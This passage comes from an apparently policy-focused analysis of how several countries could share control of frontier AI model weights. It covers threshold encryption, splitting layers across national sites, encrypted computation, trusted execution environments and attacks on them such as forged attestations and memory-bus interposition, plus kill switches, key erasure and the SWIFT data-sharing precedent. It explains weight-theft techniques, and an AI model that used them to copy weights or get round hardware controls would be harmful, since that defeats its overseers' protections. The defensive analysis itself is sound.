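The exponents add up just as the shares did before, but nobody has seen the number 42. The result opens only this message, and the holders have to cooperate again to open the next one.

For a model, the message would be the file key that decrypts one version of the weights. The partners could keep a long-lasting shared key that never exists in one place, and use it to release a separate file key for each version they approve. They can create the shared key jointly, with each holder contributing randomness, so that no dealer ever knows it. Jointly decrypting the weights themselves would be far more work. The standard cipher AES works on 16 bytes at a time, so 2 terabytes would take 125 billion joint operations.

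These methods are moving towards official evaluation. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited submissions covering threshold decryption, threshold AES and joint key generation. Teams must prove their schemes secure against participants who actively cheat, and discuss how to recover from attackers who corrupt more holders over time.

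By October 2026, NIST had collected preliminary descriptions of 60 proposals but had not confirmed deadlines for the full submissions. Cryptographers also still use varying definitions of security for threshold encryption (Brzuska, Klooß and Woo, 2025). A joint project could start with the older methods, but a finished standard is unlikely soon.

### The weights have to be readable to run

All of this protects weights only while they are in storage. Once a site decrypts them to run the model, a host that can read its chips' memory can copy the whole model, no matter how many governments approved the decryption. Encrypting the weights so that only chosen chips can decrypt them would give the host fewer opportunities to copy them, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this protection is unlikely to withstand physical attacks unless manufacturers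 harden the chips substantially.

Splitting a key among several holders works better for signing cheques than for protecting model weights. In one of Shamir's examples, a company gives each executive a card with a share of the key that signs its cheques. A machine reads any three cards, briefly rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Only the signature leaves the machine, so the key stays secret after each use. Decrypting a model, however, produces the weights the partners want to protect, and a busy site keeps them in memory for months.

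Once the holders have opened a version, they can control it only by refusing the key when servers restart. If restarts are frequent, governments will probably automate their approvals. An intruder could then attack the approval software instead of the shares.

Another problem is that the host of the training site may have kept a readable checkpoint or backup from before the encryption. It could then use the weights without the shares, so the partners would have to trust that site from the first day of training.

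Sharing is still very useful for weights that nobody is running, such as a retired model that is too dangerous to leave readable or a new one awaiting the partners' approval. It also removes most of the risk of keeping backups abroad. If five countries each store the encrypted file, a government that seizes the copy in its territory still needs two more shares to read it.

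## Running a model that no country holds whole

To protect the weights while the model is running as well as in storage, the partners have to run it without bringing the weights together. They could give each country some of the layers, which is fairly fast but lets every host read part of the model. Or they could use cryptography to compute with weights that no host can read, but this is still far too slow for a frontier model.

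### One block of layers per country

Suppose sites in five countries each hold a fifth of a model's layers. The first site turns the user's text into numbers, runs them through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second site, which runs them through its own layers and passes the results on. The fifth site picks the next token (a word or part of a word) and sends it back to the first to start the next cycle. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism and already use it inside data centres for models too large for one machine.

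Each site can read its own block of layers but never receives the others. A host country that seizes its site by force gets only a fifth of the layers, as does an employee who copies the site's weights onto a portable drive. All five hosts would have to collude to assemble the complete weights. If the project also trains the model this way, no site ever has a complete checkpoint that it could secretly keep.

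If each of the five hops takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes 250 milliseconds plus computing time, so one conversation gets at most four tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes just over four minutes, and a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers takes about 83 minutes. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar speed for Petals, a decentralised system that reached six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. Speculative decoding would raise the speed to about 12 tokens a second if a small model's drafts let each trip through the five hops produce three tokens.

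The delay slows each conversation but doesn't limit how many the sites can handle, because they can work on other conversations while one conversation's data is crossing a border. With 10,000 conversations at once, the pipeline would produce 40,000 tokens a second. If the activations for each token are 16,000 numbers of two bytes each, every link between countries would carry about 10 gigabits a second.

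Training needs much more bandwidth than running the model. A run on 20 trillion tokens over 100 days would send about 600 gigabits a second across each link, with a similar volume of corrections going the other way. Long and colleagues cite methods for compressing this traffic and a public training run that used them. But the SL5 draft's ban on direct links between enclaves would rule out a cross-border pipeline for either training or use.

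The first site also reads every user's text, and the others may be able to reconstruct it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against attackers who reconstruct the original prompt from a model's stored intermediate results.

### What a partial model is worth

Unlike a cryptographic share, which is useless by itself, a block of layers is a working part of the model. In today's language models, each layer mostly adds a correction to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them, so a model with a few layers missing may still work, but badly. Engineers use this to make models smaller by removing some layers, then repairing the damage with further training that is short compared with the original run.

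This suggests that hosts that together hold four-fifths of the layers could be close to having the whole model. How close is unclear, because engineers prune the layers that matter least, and the earlier experiments on split models suggest that performance depends heavily on which parts are missing.

Long and colleagues describe how an attacker could freeze the layers it holds and train replacements for the others, but they don't measure how much computation this would take. Freezing four-fifths of the layers reduces the computation for each training example by only about a quarter to a half, because the data still has to pass through them. Any larger saving has to come from needing fewer examples.

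They think that participants in a volunteer network very likely couldn't carry out an attack that needs more than a tenth of the compute used in the original training. A government has more resources. A host with one of five equal sites would need 500 days to repeat the original run, so it could carry out an attack that needs a tenth of that compute in 50 days.

Some hosts could train replacements for missing blocks with less compute by recording the traffic between blocks. If the hosts of blocks 2 and 4 collude, they see everything that enters and leaves block 3, and can train a substitute to produce the same outputs without running the rest of the model. The host of block 2 may be able to imitate block 1 on its own, because it can submit prompts and record the activations that arrive. The partners can make this harder by giving likely allies adjacent blocks, so that the allies see only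 what enters and leaves a long stretch of missing layers, which is harder to imitate than one block.

### Making blocks from different dates incompatible

A spy could also steal the blocks one at a time over several months. Long and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research published a defence against this in May 2026. Their Unextractable Protocol Models regularly change the blocks so that the current ones still work together but no longer fit blocks copied earlier.

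To illustrate with single numbers, suppose the first block multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The sites pick a random number, such as 2. The first site multiplies its weight by 2 and the second divides its weight by 2, which gives 12 and 2.5, and the product is still 30. The next change uses 4 and gives 48 and 0.625, which also multiply to 30. But a thief who copied the first block after the first change and the second block after the second change has 12 and 0.625, which multiply to 7.5.

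In a real model, the random number is a large matrix, and the second site applies its inverse. For a model whose layers pass on 2,048 numbers per token, the matrix has about 4 million entries. A thief who stole two blocks at different times would need to know the combined effect of every change made between the two thefts. The sites delete each matrix after using it, so there should be no record to steal.

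Long and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text as well as before, provided the sites kept a high-precision copy of the weights to stop rounding errors from building up. A change every 30 seconds added about 3% to response times and 10% to memory use. When they trained several sizes of the older GPT-2 model, the method added 1.6% to the training time and the final error was practically the same. They ran all the tests on single machines that simulated a network, so the method still needs a test over real distances.

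They then stitched together blocks from different moments. The resulting model was about as bad as one with random weights, and repairing it took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. A host with one of five equal sites would need 300 days to do 60% of the original run.

A five-country project shouldn't count on that figure, because repair could take much less. In the experiment, each layer was its own block, so every boundary between layers was mismatched. A model split among five countries would have only four mismatched boundaries, and most neighbouring layers would still fit together.

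If the same prompt goes through the model on both dates, a thief who recorded the activations each time can take a shortcut and work out the missing matrix with ordinary algebra. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent in a network of volunteers. But a member government could submit the same long prompt in January and again in March, and its spies would only need to record the activations at the right sites.

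The method also makes oversight harder. Long and colleagues warn that it prevents safety evaluators from inspecting the weights, and partners in a joint project may want to inspect them before agreeing to use a model.

### A host with a fifth or half of the machines

Long and colleagues assume that blocks are assigned to machines at random and that an attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines. In a transformer, every block depends on the matrices at both its boundaries, so the attacker must obtain all the blocks within three consecutive changes. If the attacker controls a fraction p of a large pool of machines, and the project runs one copy of each of five blocks, the chance of obtaining all five within any given three consecutive changes is (1 − (1 − p)³)⁵.

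| Attacker's share of the machines | Chance in any three consecutive changes | Chance within a year, with a change every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 4 trillion | 1 in 4 million |
| 1% | 1 in 43 million | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | practically certain |
| 50% | 51% | practically certain |

The defence works well against a volunteer with one machine in a thousand, but a country that hosts a fifth of the machines would usually collect the whole model within half an hour. Running spare copies of each block makes this easier, and with three copies the 2.8% rises to 49%. A country with half the machines would sometimes hold all five blocks at the same moment, and blocks held at the same moment fit together without repair.

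Countries should therefore not receive blocks at random. If each country keeps the same block permanently, a host with a fifth of the machines never gets more than a fifth of the layers. The changing matrices then only need to protect against spies who steal from several countries at different times.

A country with half the chips is harder to fit into this arrangement. The pipeline runs at full speed only if each country's share of the layers matches its share of the chips, so this country would hold half the model. If the partners limit it to a fifth of the layers, the other countries have to run four-fifths of the model on half the chips. The pipeline then runs at 62.5% of full speed, and three-quarters of the large country's chips are idle.

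This suggests that the partners should assign each block permanently, give all of a country's machines the same block, and count likely allies as one country. They should also limit each country's share of the layers, even if some of its chips then stand idle. The right limit depends on how easily a host could replace the layers it lacks. Without good measurements for frontier models, an equal share is a more cautious limit than half.

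### Calculating with shares

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate with a secret while each sees only a share of it. Suppose two servers hold shares of a secret weight, 7, and a secret input, 5, again in arithmetic modulo 97. The shares of the weight are 50 and 54, which add up to 104, or 7. The shares of the input are 30 and 72, which add up to 102, or 5. To add the two secrets, each server adds its own two shares, without communicating with the other. The results are 80 and 29, which add up to 109, or 12.

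Multiplication takes some preparation. A dealer picks two random numbers, say 10 and 20, and gives the servers shares of both numbers and of their product, 200, or 6. The servers then reveal two differences, 7 − 10 = −3 and 5 − 20 = −15. They reveal nothing about the secrets, because the servers don't know the 10 or the 20. The product is

6 + (−3)(20) + (−15)(10) + (−3)(−15) = −159,

which is 35 modulo 97. Each server calculates its part of this sum from its own shares, so neither sees the 7, the 5 or the 35. Every multiplication uses up fresh random numbers.

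A language model needs billions of these multiplications. The servers can send the messages for many of them together, but other steps, such as comparing numbers, require several rounds of messages, one after another. Zhou and colleagues report that PUMA, the first such system tested on a 7-billion-parameter model, used three parties and took about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days.

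*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), the fastest recent system in this group, is much quicker. It ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 to 64 tokens of text in 5.6 to 8.9 seconds, using two servers with one graphics chip each. By default, it treats the weights as public and hides only the user's data, but it can also work with weights held as shares.

Distance would remove most of that improvement. The projections for two smaller models on different networks imply about 93 rounds of messages per layer. If a 32-layer model needed as many per layer and each round took 50 milliseconds, the servers would spend about two and a half minutes waiting for each new token. They could serve many users during that time, because a whole batch of requests shares each delay. For this reason, *Beyond Latency* (2026), which compares cryptographic methods on links with a 70-millisecond round trip, measures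 throughput with 128 requests in a batch.

Batching doesn't reduce the one-time random material. Ma and colleagues needed 134 gigabytes of it for 64 tokens, or about 2 gigabytes per token. At that rate, a million tokens would use up about 2 petabytes, and a frontier model would need far more.

The two servers must not collude, and both must follow the protocol. The dealer is another risk, because if it passed its random numbers to one server, that server could unmask the secrets. Two rival governments might trust each other not to collude, but they would still have to agree on a dealer or generate the random material together.

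More countries can take part if they use Shamir secret sharing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, note that most earlier protocols support at most four parties. In the standard five-party version of their approach, any two parties can collude without learning anything. Putting several numbers into each share speeds up the calculation, but it can then withstand fewer colluders. The researchers tested the approach on image-recognition networks, which are much smaller than frontier language models. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, also used small models and found that adding parties slowed responses even with no network delay.

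### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result without the key. It avoids the constant messages between countries, but the arithmetic is very slow. In the common scheme for neural networks, each ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the computer has to refresh it through bootstrapping, a process that takes a lot of computation.

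*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported taking 366 seconds to process a 128-token input with an 8-billion-parameter model. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 85 seconds for the same task on one chip and 22 seconds on eight. Those times cover only processing the input. Generating an answer takes longer because the model has to run again for every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reported 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters.

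| System | Model size | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, as reported by Zhou and colleagues | 7 billion | Write one token | about 5 minutes |
| Ma and colleagues | 7 billion | Process 16 to 64 tokens | 5.6 to 8.9 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | 8 billion | Read 128 tokens | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues, eight chips | 8 billion | Read 128 tokens | 22 seconds |
| *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* | 124 million | Write one token | 544 seconds |

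A model with 2 trillion parameters is about 250 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter models here. More chips would help, but these methods have to keep improving for a long time before they can serve ordinary users. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, still put cryptographic methods at hundreds of seconds per token.

The homomorphic systems of Fan and You are also a poor fit for a joint project, because they encrypt the user's input to hide it from the host but leave the weights readable. To hide the weights too, the partners would have to encrypt them, and most of the computation would then consist of multiplying two encrypted numbers. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes that operation as requiring substantially more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted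 one.

If the partners accepted the overhead, they could divide the decryption key among five countries. The host would see neither the prompts nor the weights, and three of the five would have to cooperate to decrypt each answer. They would also have to check what they decrypt, because an encrypted answer looks the same as an encrypted piece of the model, and a dishonest host could send them the weights a little at a time.

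The partners could reduce the overhead by protecting only a small part of the system. Goertzel proposes this in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* for a decentralised AI based partly on logic. Only the component that chooses the next step of reasoning would run under multi-party computation. Goertzel concedes that a large enough group of colluding participants could still misuse that component, and that an outsider could learn to imitate it from its outputs. In a neural network, the protected part might be a few layers, but a thief with all the others might be able to train replacements with fairly little compute.

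### When one country leaves

A pipeline with one block per country stops as soon as any country switches off its site. Accidents can stop it too. If each of five sites works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five work at the same time only about 95% of the time.

Keeping copies of each block in several countries makes the pipeline more reliable, but every host then holds more of the model.

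| Countries that hold each block | Share of the layers in each country | Most that two countries hold together | Withdrawals the model always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 2 |

The last row divides the model into ten blocks and gives each block to a different group of three countries. Each country therefore holds six blocks, just as each person holds keys to six of the ten locks in the padlock version of a three-of-five scheme. Any three countries can run the model, and any two lack only one block. A single missing key is enough to keep the padlocked cabinet shut, but a government might be able to retrain a missing tenth of a model.

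Encrypted backups would be safer than readable copies. Each country would run one block, and the partners would store an encrypted backup of every block under a key that any three of the five countries could rebuild together. If one country left, three of the remaining four could recover its block and move it to another site. Two colluding countries would still have only 40% of the layers in readable form. The service would stop during the move. Each change of the matrices would also make old backups incompatible with the current blocks. A project mainly worried about spies could change the matrices once a week and make new backups each time.

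Withdrawal is also a problem for multi-party computation. A two-server system stops if either server leaves. Shamir's three-of-five scheme encodes each secret in a parabola and gives each country one point on it, so any three countries can rebuild the weights. But multiplying two secrets produces a fourth-degree curve, which takes five points to determine, so all five countries have to take part in every multiplication. If one left, the other four could continue by making new shares from straight lines, but any two of them could then rebuild the weights.

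A model with homomorphically encrypted weights would cope best with a country's withdrawal. Every country could store a full encrypted copy, so another site could take over if the host withdrew, and decryption would still work if two of the five key holders left. The obstacle is speed. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* projects about 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token for an 8-billion-parameter model.

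## Hardware that hides the weights from the host

Those cryptographic methods are slow because the computer never decrypts the weights. A faster option is to decrypt them inside a chip that the host possesses but can't read. The chip runs the model at close to normal speed, and the partners rely on the chip's construction to keep the host out. Cloud companies already use chips with this kind of protection, but the manufacturers don't promise it will withstand someone who can open the server.

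### From the factory key to the running model

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to hide data from whoever runs the machine. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer secures it, and a customer controls the data. In a joint project, the host would run the chips and the partners would control the weights.

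A protected site would work like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer builds a secret signing key, the root key, into each chip.
2. When a server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing one character of the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and sends it to the key holders abroad. Engineers call this signed statement an attestation.
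4. The key holders check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software they have approved. If enough of them agree, they release the key to the weights file.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected area and runs the model.
6. If the chip detects tampering, it erases its keys.

The small devices that banks use to guard keys commonly erase the keys when someone tampers with the device, but for AI accelerators this is still mostly a proposal. The other steps use technology already on sale, although key release by several governments would be new.

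A large model runs on many accelerators, so the protection has to cover the connections between them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's system encrypts the links between the main processor and the accelerators, and the links among the accelerators. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* dates protection for accelerators to 2023. *πCreds* (2026) reports that the protection slows many language-model workloads only slightly, because most of the overhead comes from moving data between the processor and the accelerator.

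The partners would have to trust the manufacturer. If it certified a false root key, an ordinary computer could pass as a protected chip. A government with power over the manufacturer might order it to certify one. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so the arrangement would suit Washington better than its partners. Outsiders also can't easily check the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

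Another weakness of attestation is that it identifies the software on a machine but not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that divert a connection after attestation. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. In a joint project, the key holders might check a genuine server and then send the key to another machine that the host can read.

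### What TEE.fail showed for under $1,000

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a person with physical access to a server could defeat these protections with equipment costing under $1,000. They built it from second-hand parts, using tools that a hobbyist would own. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000.

The weakness is in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can learn from the repetitions. If an army's code always turned "attack" into "XQZ", a spy who saw "XQZ" before every attack would soon know what it meant without the key. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had stronger protection but covered only 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this as a general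 trend of designers giving up resistance to physical attack for speed and scale.

Chuang and colleagues used the weakness to extract an attestation-signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign false attestations for other computers. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, notes that one forged report contained nonsensical fingerprints and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

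The researchers also ran AI workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's checks. They could present an attestation from a different computer as their own, so they didn't need to break into an Nvidia accelerator. If a host did this, the key holders could follow every rule and still release the weights to a machine that the host can read.

The manufacturers don't regard this as a fault they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice to customers, repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside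 a laboratory, and said that software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat that TEEs are supposed to protect against. The manufacturers' position is still defensible for their usual customers, who rent machines from a cloud company and trust it to guard the building. It isn't defensible for a joint project, because the partners want to keep out the same party that guards the building.

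### New attacks in 2026

Researchers published two further attacks in September 2026. For *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a cheap device that makes a server's memory discard some of what the processor writes to it. The processor then reads old data, which decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that a newer version is missing. The attack interferes with protected machines on both Intel and AMD processors, and on Intel's it can forge attestations. Earlier devices slowed the memory down, which might have made them detectable, but this one runs at full speed.

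*Mior* (2026), a software attack on AMD's protection, requires no device. It lets the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, read and change protected memory or forge attestations. A host that operates the site would normally control the hypervisor.

Better chips could close some of these gaps. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a related attack to the repetitive encryption, and says the fix requires changing the processor's hardware. But a chip's electromagnetic signals and changing power use can also reveal something about the numbers it is processing. *Kraken* (2026) includes a proof of concept that picks up, from a distance, signals related to a language model's weights. According to the paper, extracting all of a model's billions or trillions of weights would be hard, but a thief may not need all of them. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that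 extracting weights by measuring power is harder than people think. These signals are therefore a less urgent problem than forged attestations, which expose the whole model at once.

### A host with laboratories, time and spare chips

*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, because a criminal would first have to get inside. Chuang and colleagues suggest two defences: checking that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting only listed processors known to be in one. Either would stop someone with a server in a garage, but neither would stop the host, whose data centre would pass both checks.

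A host state could also buy chips of the same type and practise on them for years. It could then take chips from the joint site to a national laboratory and report them as broken. If a site has 10,000 accelerators and 5% fail each year, about ten leave every week, so a few extra might go unnoticed.

A thief with more chips has more chances to extract a key. If each chip has a 90% chance of detecting tampering and erasing its keys in time, a thief has a 10% chance of success with one chip and an 88% chance of at least one success with 20. One success can be enough if it yields a key that the thief can use to forge attestations.

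Chips, unlike copies of a file, can be counted, though. The partners could therefore require the host to hand over every failed chip, and they could refuse keys to any chip that had left service. They would have to do this equally well everywhere because, as Jang argues, the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre that holds them.

### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe the secure weight module, a device designed to resist attackers of this kind. It would store the weights and do all the computing with them inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. The experts they consulted ranked it eighth in importance among AI security priorities, and ranked TEEs and similar protections fourth.

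The module would do little more than accept a user's text and return the model's answer. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could use to read out the weights. The chip would keep the weights and the users' data in different areas of memory, connected by fixed pathways that prevent weights from leaking into the users' area. A separate monitor would check that the chip was performing only permitted operations. A design this narrow might be simple enough for engineers to prove its security properties mathematically, which Gekker and colleagues consider impractical for ordinary processors.

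The sealed devices that guard banks' keys contain fairly simple circuits, while a weight module has to contain one or more powerful AI accelerators. If a model needs 20 accelerators and each has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails that year is 64%. The host's technicians couldn't open the module to replace a failed chip, so the partners would need spare chips inside it or a supply of new modules.

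Nobody has built a complete module. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they think the whole device is probably several years from production. Existing tamper-resistance standards weren't written explicitly with state attackers in mind. The module also wouldn't prevent distillation. Returning less detailed answers or adding noise to them might help, but Gekker and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

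Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that absolute tamper-proofing is unrealistic, so hardware for international agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do. This protects weights less well than most things inspectors monitor, because a host may already have its copy by the time they find a broken seal. Still, if a host could copy the weights only by breaking a seal, it would have to accept that its partners would find out, and they would regain some of the warning that the 1946 planners wanted.

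### Weights built into silicon

Another way to make a model harder to copy is to build its weights permanently into a chip's circuits. The Canadian company Taalas has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip, called HC1, produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Taalas built it for speed and low cost, and the model's weights were already public, so HC1 doesn't test whether this design can keep weights secret. In August 2026, AMD announced an agreement to buy Taalas and said it would add the technology to its accelerator plans (AMD, 2026).

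If nobody could read the weights out of such chips, the model would become a physical asset again. A host that seized a fifth of the chips would have a fifth of the project's capacity to run the model and couldn't make more. Geographic balancing would then work much as it would have for plutonium.

A host could still read out the weights, however. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes chips of this kind, estimates that recovering the weights by taking a chip apart and photographing its layers would cost about $50,000. Measuring the chip's power use might be cheaper, since fixed weights produce repeated patterns. Taalas's next generation of chips is aimed at models of about 20 billion parameters, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). If each chip held 20 billion parameters, a 2-trillion-parameter model would need 100 different chips, and recovering all its weights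 would cost about $5 million. That would deter a small company, but it is very little for a government that would otherwise spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The chip factory is another weak point, because its production files would contain the weights. CBINEWS reports that HC1 uses a process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A project that ordered all its chips from one factory would give that factory's host country access to the complete model, unless the project could keep the files secret there. Splitting the order among factories in several countries would reduce this risk.

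Updates are also slow because HC1 can run only the model built into it, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, so a new model requires new chips. Taalas changes two of a chip's more than 100 layers for each model and says this takes about two months. Between versions, operators can adjust the model with small sets of extra weights called adapters. A host could use adapters to train away the model's refusals, so the partners would probably want chips that accept only adapters they have signed.

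The partners also couldn't erase a model built into silicon. If they discovered it was dangerous, they would have to collect or destroy the chips, and a host that had seized its site wouldn't let them.

### What a kill switch can do

Proposals for controlling AI hardware often include a kill switch, which lets someone outside a data centre disable its chips. This can deny compute, but it doesn't protect the weights.

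A switch that waits for a command is easy to defeat, because the host can disconnect the site. Ansari describes a more robust design that gives each chip a usage allowance, which falls as the chip calculates. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence, so disconnecting the site only makes it shut down sooner. The design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip so that an attacker couldn't simply remove one component. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. Ansari says the design still needs research and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of such mechanisms.

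| | Remote switch or expiring allowance | Erasing the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Seized chips | Stop working | Can still run other models |
| Weights still encrypted on the site | No added protection | Unreadable without new keys |
| Readable copy made earlier | Still runs on other chips | Still runs on any chips |

If the partners renew the allowances every week, a host that seizes the site could use the chips for up to seven days, far longer than it needs to copy a readable model. It could then move the copy to chips without a switch. The switch would still prevent the host from using thousands of seized accelerators, but it would do little to prevent misuse that needs only a few copies.

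### Erasing the keys before a takeover

Erasure could prevent the copying itself, if it happened soon enough. Against a host state, it would work only under several conditions:

- The site has no readable backups or checkpoints, so that everything on it depends on keys the chips can erase.
- The host hasn't already taken the keys or the weights in an earlier covert attack.
- The chips can detect the takeover and erase their keys without the host's network or electricity.
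- Erasure also clears the decrypted weights from memory. An accelerator that writes 3 terabytes a second could overwrite 200 gigabytes in less than a tenth of a second, but it would need power while it did so.
- The partners have an encrypted backup and its key shares abroad, so they can afford to erase.

Soldiers entering the building would be an obvious trigger, but the chips cannot detect them directly. One solution is for keys to expire unless the partners renew them. With daily renewal, a host that cuts the connection has up to a day to attack chips that still hold the weights. Renewal every ten minutes leaves much less time, but it also lets ordinary network faults erase the keys. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If that downtime came in 20-minute interruptions, the site would lose its keys about 26 times a year.

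Sensors in sealed modules would also produce false alarms. If a site has 500 modules and each gives one false alarm every 50 years, the site has ten a year, or 500 for every real seizure if the yearly risk of seizure is 2%. If each alarm erases only its own module, the site temporarily loses 0.2% of its capacity, whereas erasing everything at each alarm would close the site ten times a year. The partners would do better to erase one module at a time, and the whole site only when several alarms come together. They would also have to investigate single alarms, since a careful host might attack one module at a time.

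Sometimes the partners would have a warning, such as troops gathering near the site, and could erase the keys themselves. If erasing them would close the site for a day and cost $10 million, and losing the weights would cost $1 billion, erasing is worthwhile once the chance of an imminent seizure exceeds about 1%. Without a backup, a false alarm could cost as much as the seizure, so the partners would probably wait too long.

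A host could keep setting off harmless alarms until the sensors were made less sensitive. The partners could also abuse the system by refusing to restart a site after an erasure. The encrypted file can stay on the site, so restarting requires only new keys, but under a 3-of-5 rule any three holders can block their release. If an accidental erasure happened during a political dispute, three other governments could keep the model from an innocent host for as long as they wished.

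## Two precedents: SWIFT's message records and the internet's root key

No group of countries has yet jointly held a frontier AI model, but other copyable assets have had owners, users or keyholders in many countries for years. Two well-documented examples are the messages banks send one another about payments and the key at the top of the internet's naming system.

### Every message in two countries

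SWIFT is a cooperative owned by banks and based in La Hulpe, Belgium. It carries the messages in which one bank tells another whom to pay, so its records include the names of payers and payees, though it doesn't move the money itself. In 2005 it carried 2.5 billion messages, including 1.6 billion for Europe and 467 million for the Americas, according to *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the European Union's data protection authorities.

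Swift then had one operating centre in the European Union and one in the United States. Each stored every message for 124 days, in case a centre lost data or two banks disagreed about what they had sent. A payment order from Madrid to Munich was thus also stored on an American server for four months, even if neither bank did business in the United States. At the 2005 rate of traffic, each centre held about 850 million messages at a time.

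After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began sending the American centre administrative subpoenas, which an official can issue to make a third party hand over information. Swift told European investigators in 2006 that it had received 64 and complied with all of them. The subpoenas covered periods of up to several weeks and any transactions that related, or might relate, to terrorism, including messages between banks inside the EU.

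Swift negotiated some limits on how the Treasury could use the data. It copied the requested messages into a "black box" owned by the American government. The Treasury ran focused searches only after the messages were in the box, so the box presumably held many messages about people whom nobody suspected of anything.

This went on for more than four years, until newspapers reported it in June 2006. The banks had lost no messages and the service worked as usual, so customers had no reason to notice. The European Central Bank knew but had not told the privacy authorities.

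The Belgian data protection authority ruled in September 2006 that Swift had committed a "hidden, systematic, massive and long-term violation" of European principles. In November the Article 29 Working Party also found the transfers illegal. It held that Belgian law covered Swift's records wherever Swift processed them, and that privately negotiated controls were no substitute for independent supervision. Swift objected strongly in *Global solution needed to balance data privacy concerns with security* and complained that the regulators had turned down its requests for a meeting. The Belgian authority closed its case in December 2008, concluding that Swift complied with Belgian law.

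Two governments had legal claims over the same records, and the one with a complete set on its territory was the first to get what it wanted. The European findings put pressure on Swift to change its system, but they couldn't undo the copying the Treasury had already done.

### Moving the complete set to Switzerland

Swift decided in 2007 to divide its network into zones. The board approved €150 million for the zones, a new centre in Switzerland and a control facility in Hong Kong, according to Electronic Payments International's *SWIFT to revamp fees*. Swift wanted to calm concerns about the subpoenas, but it also expected the change to add capacity and reduce costs.

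Swift's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the zones work. Banks in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland belong to a European zone, and American banks belong to a Trans-Atlantic zone. Swift assigns banks elsewhere to one of these zones, partly according to their preference. Two centres store each zone's internal messages, and all three centres store messages that pass between the zones.

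| Centre | Messages within the European zone | Messages within the Trans-Atlantic zone | Messages between the zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No | Yes | Yes |

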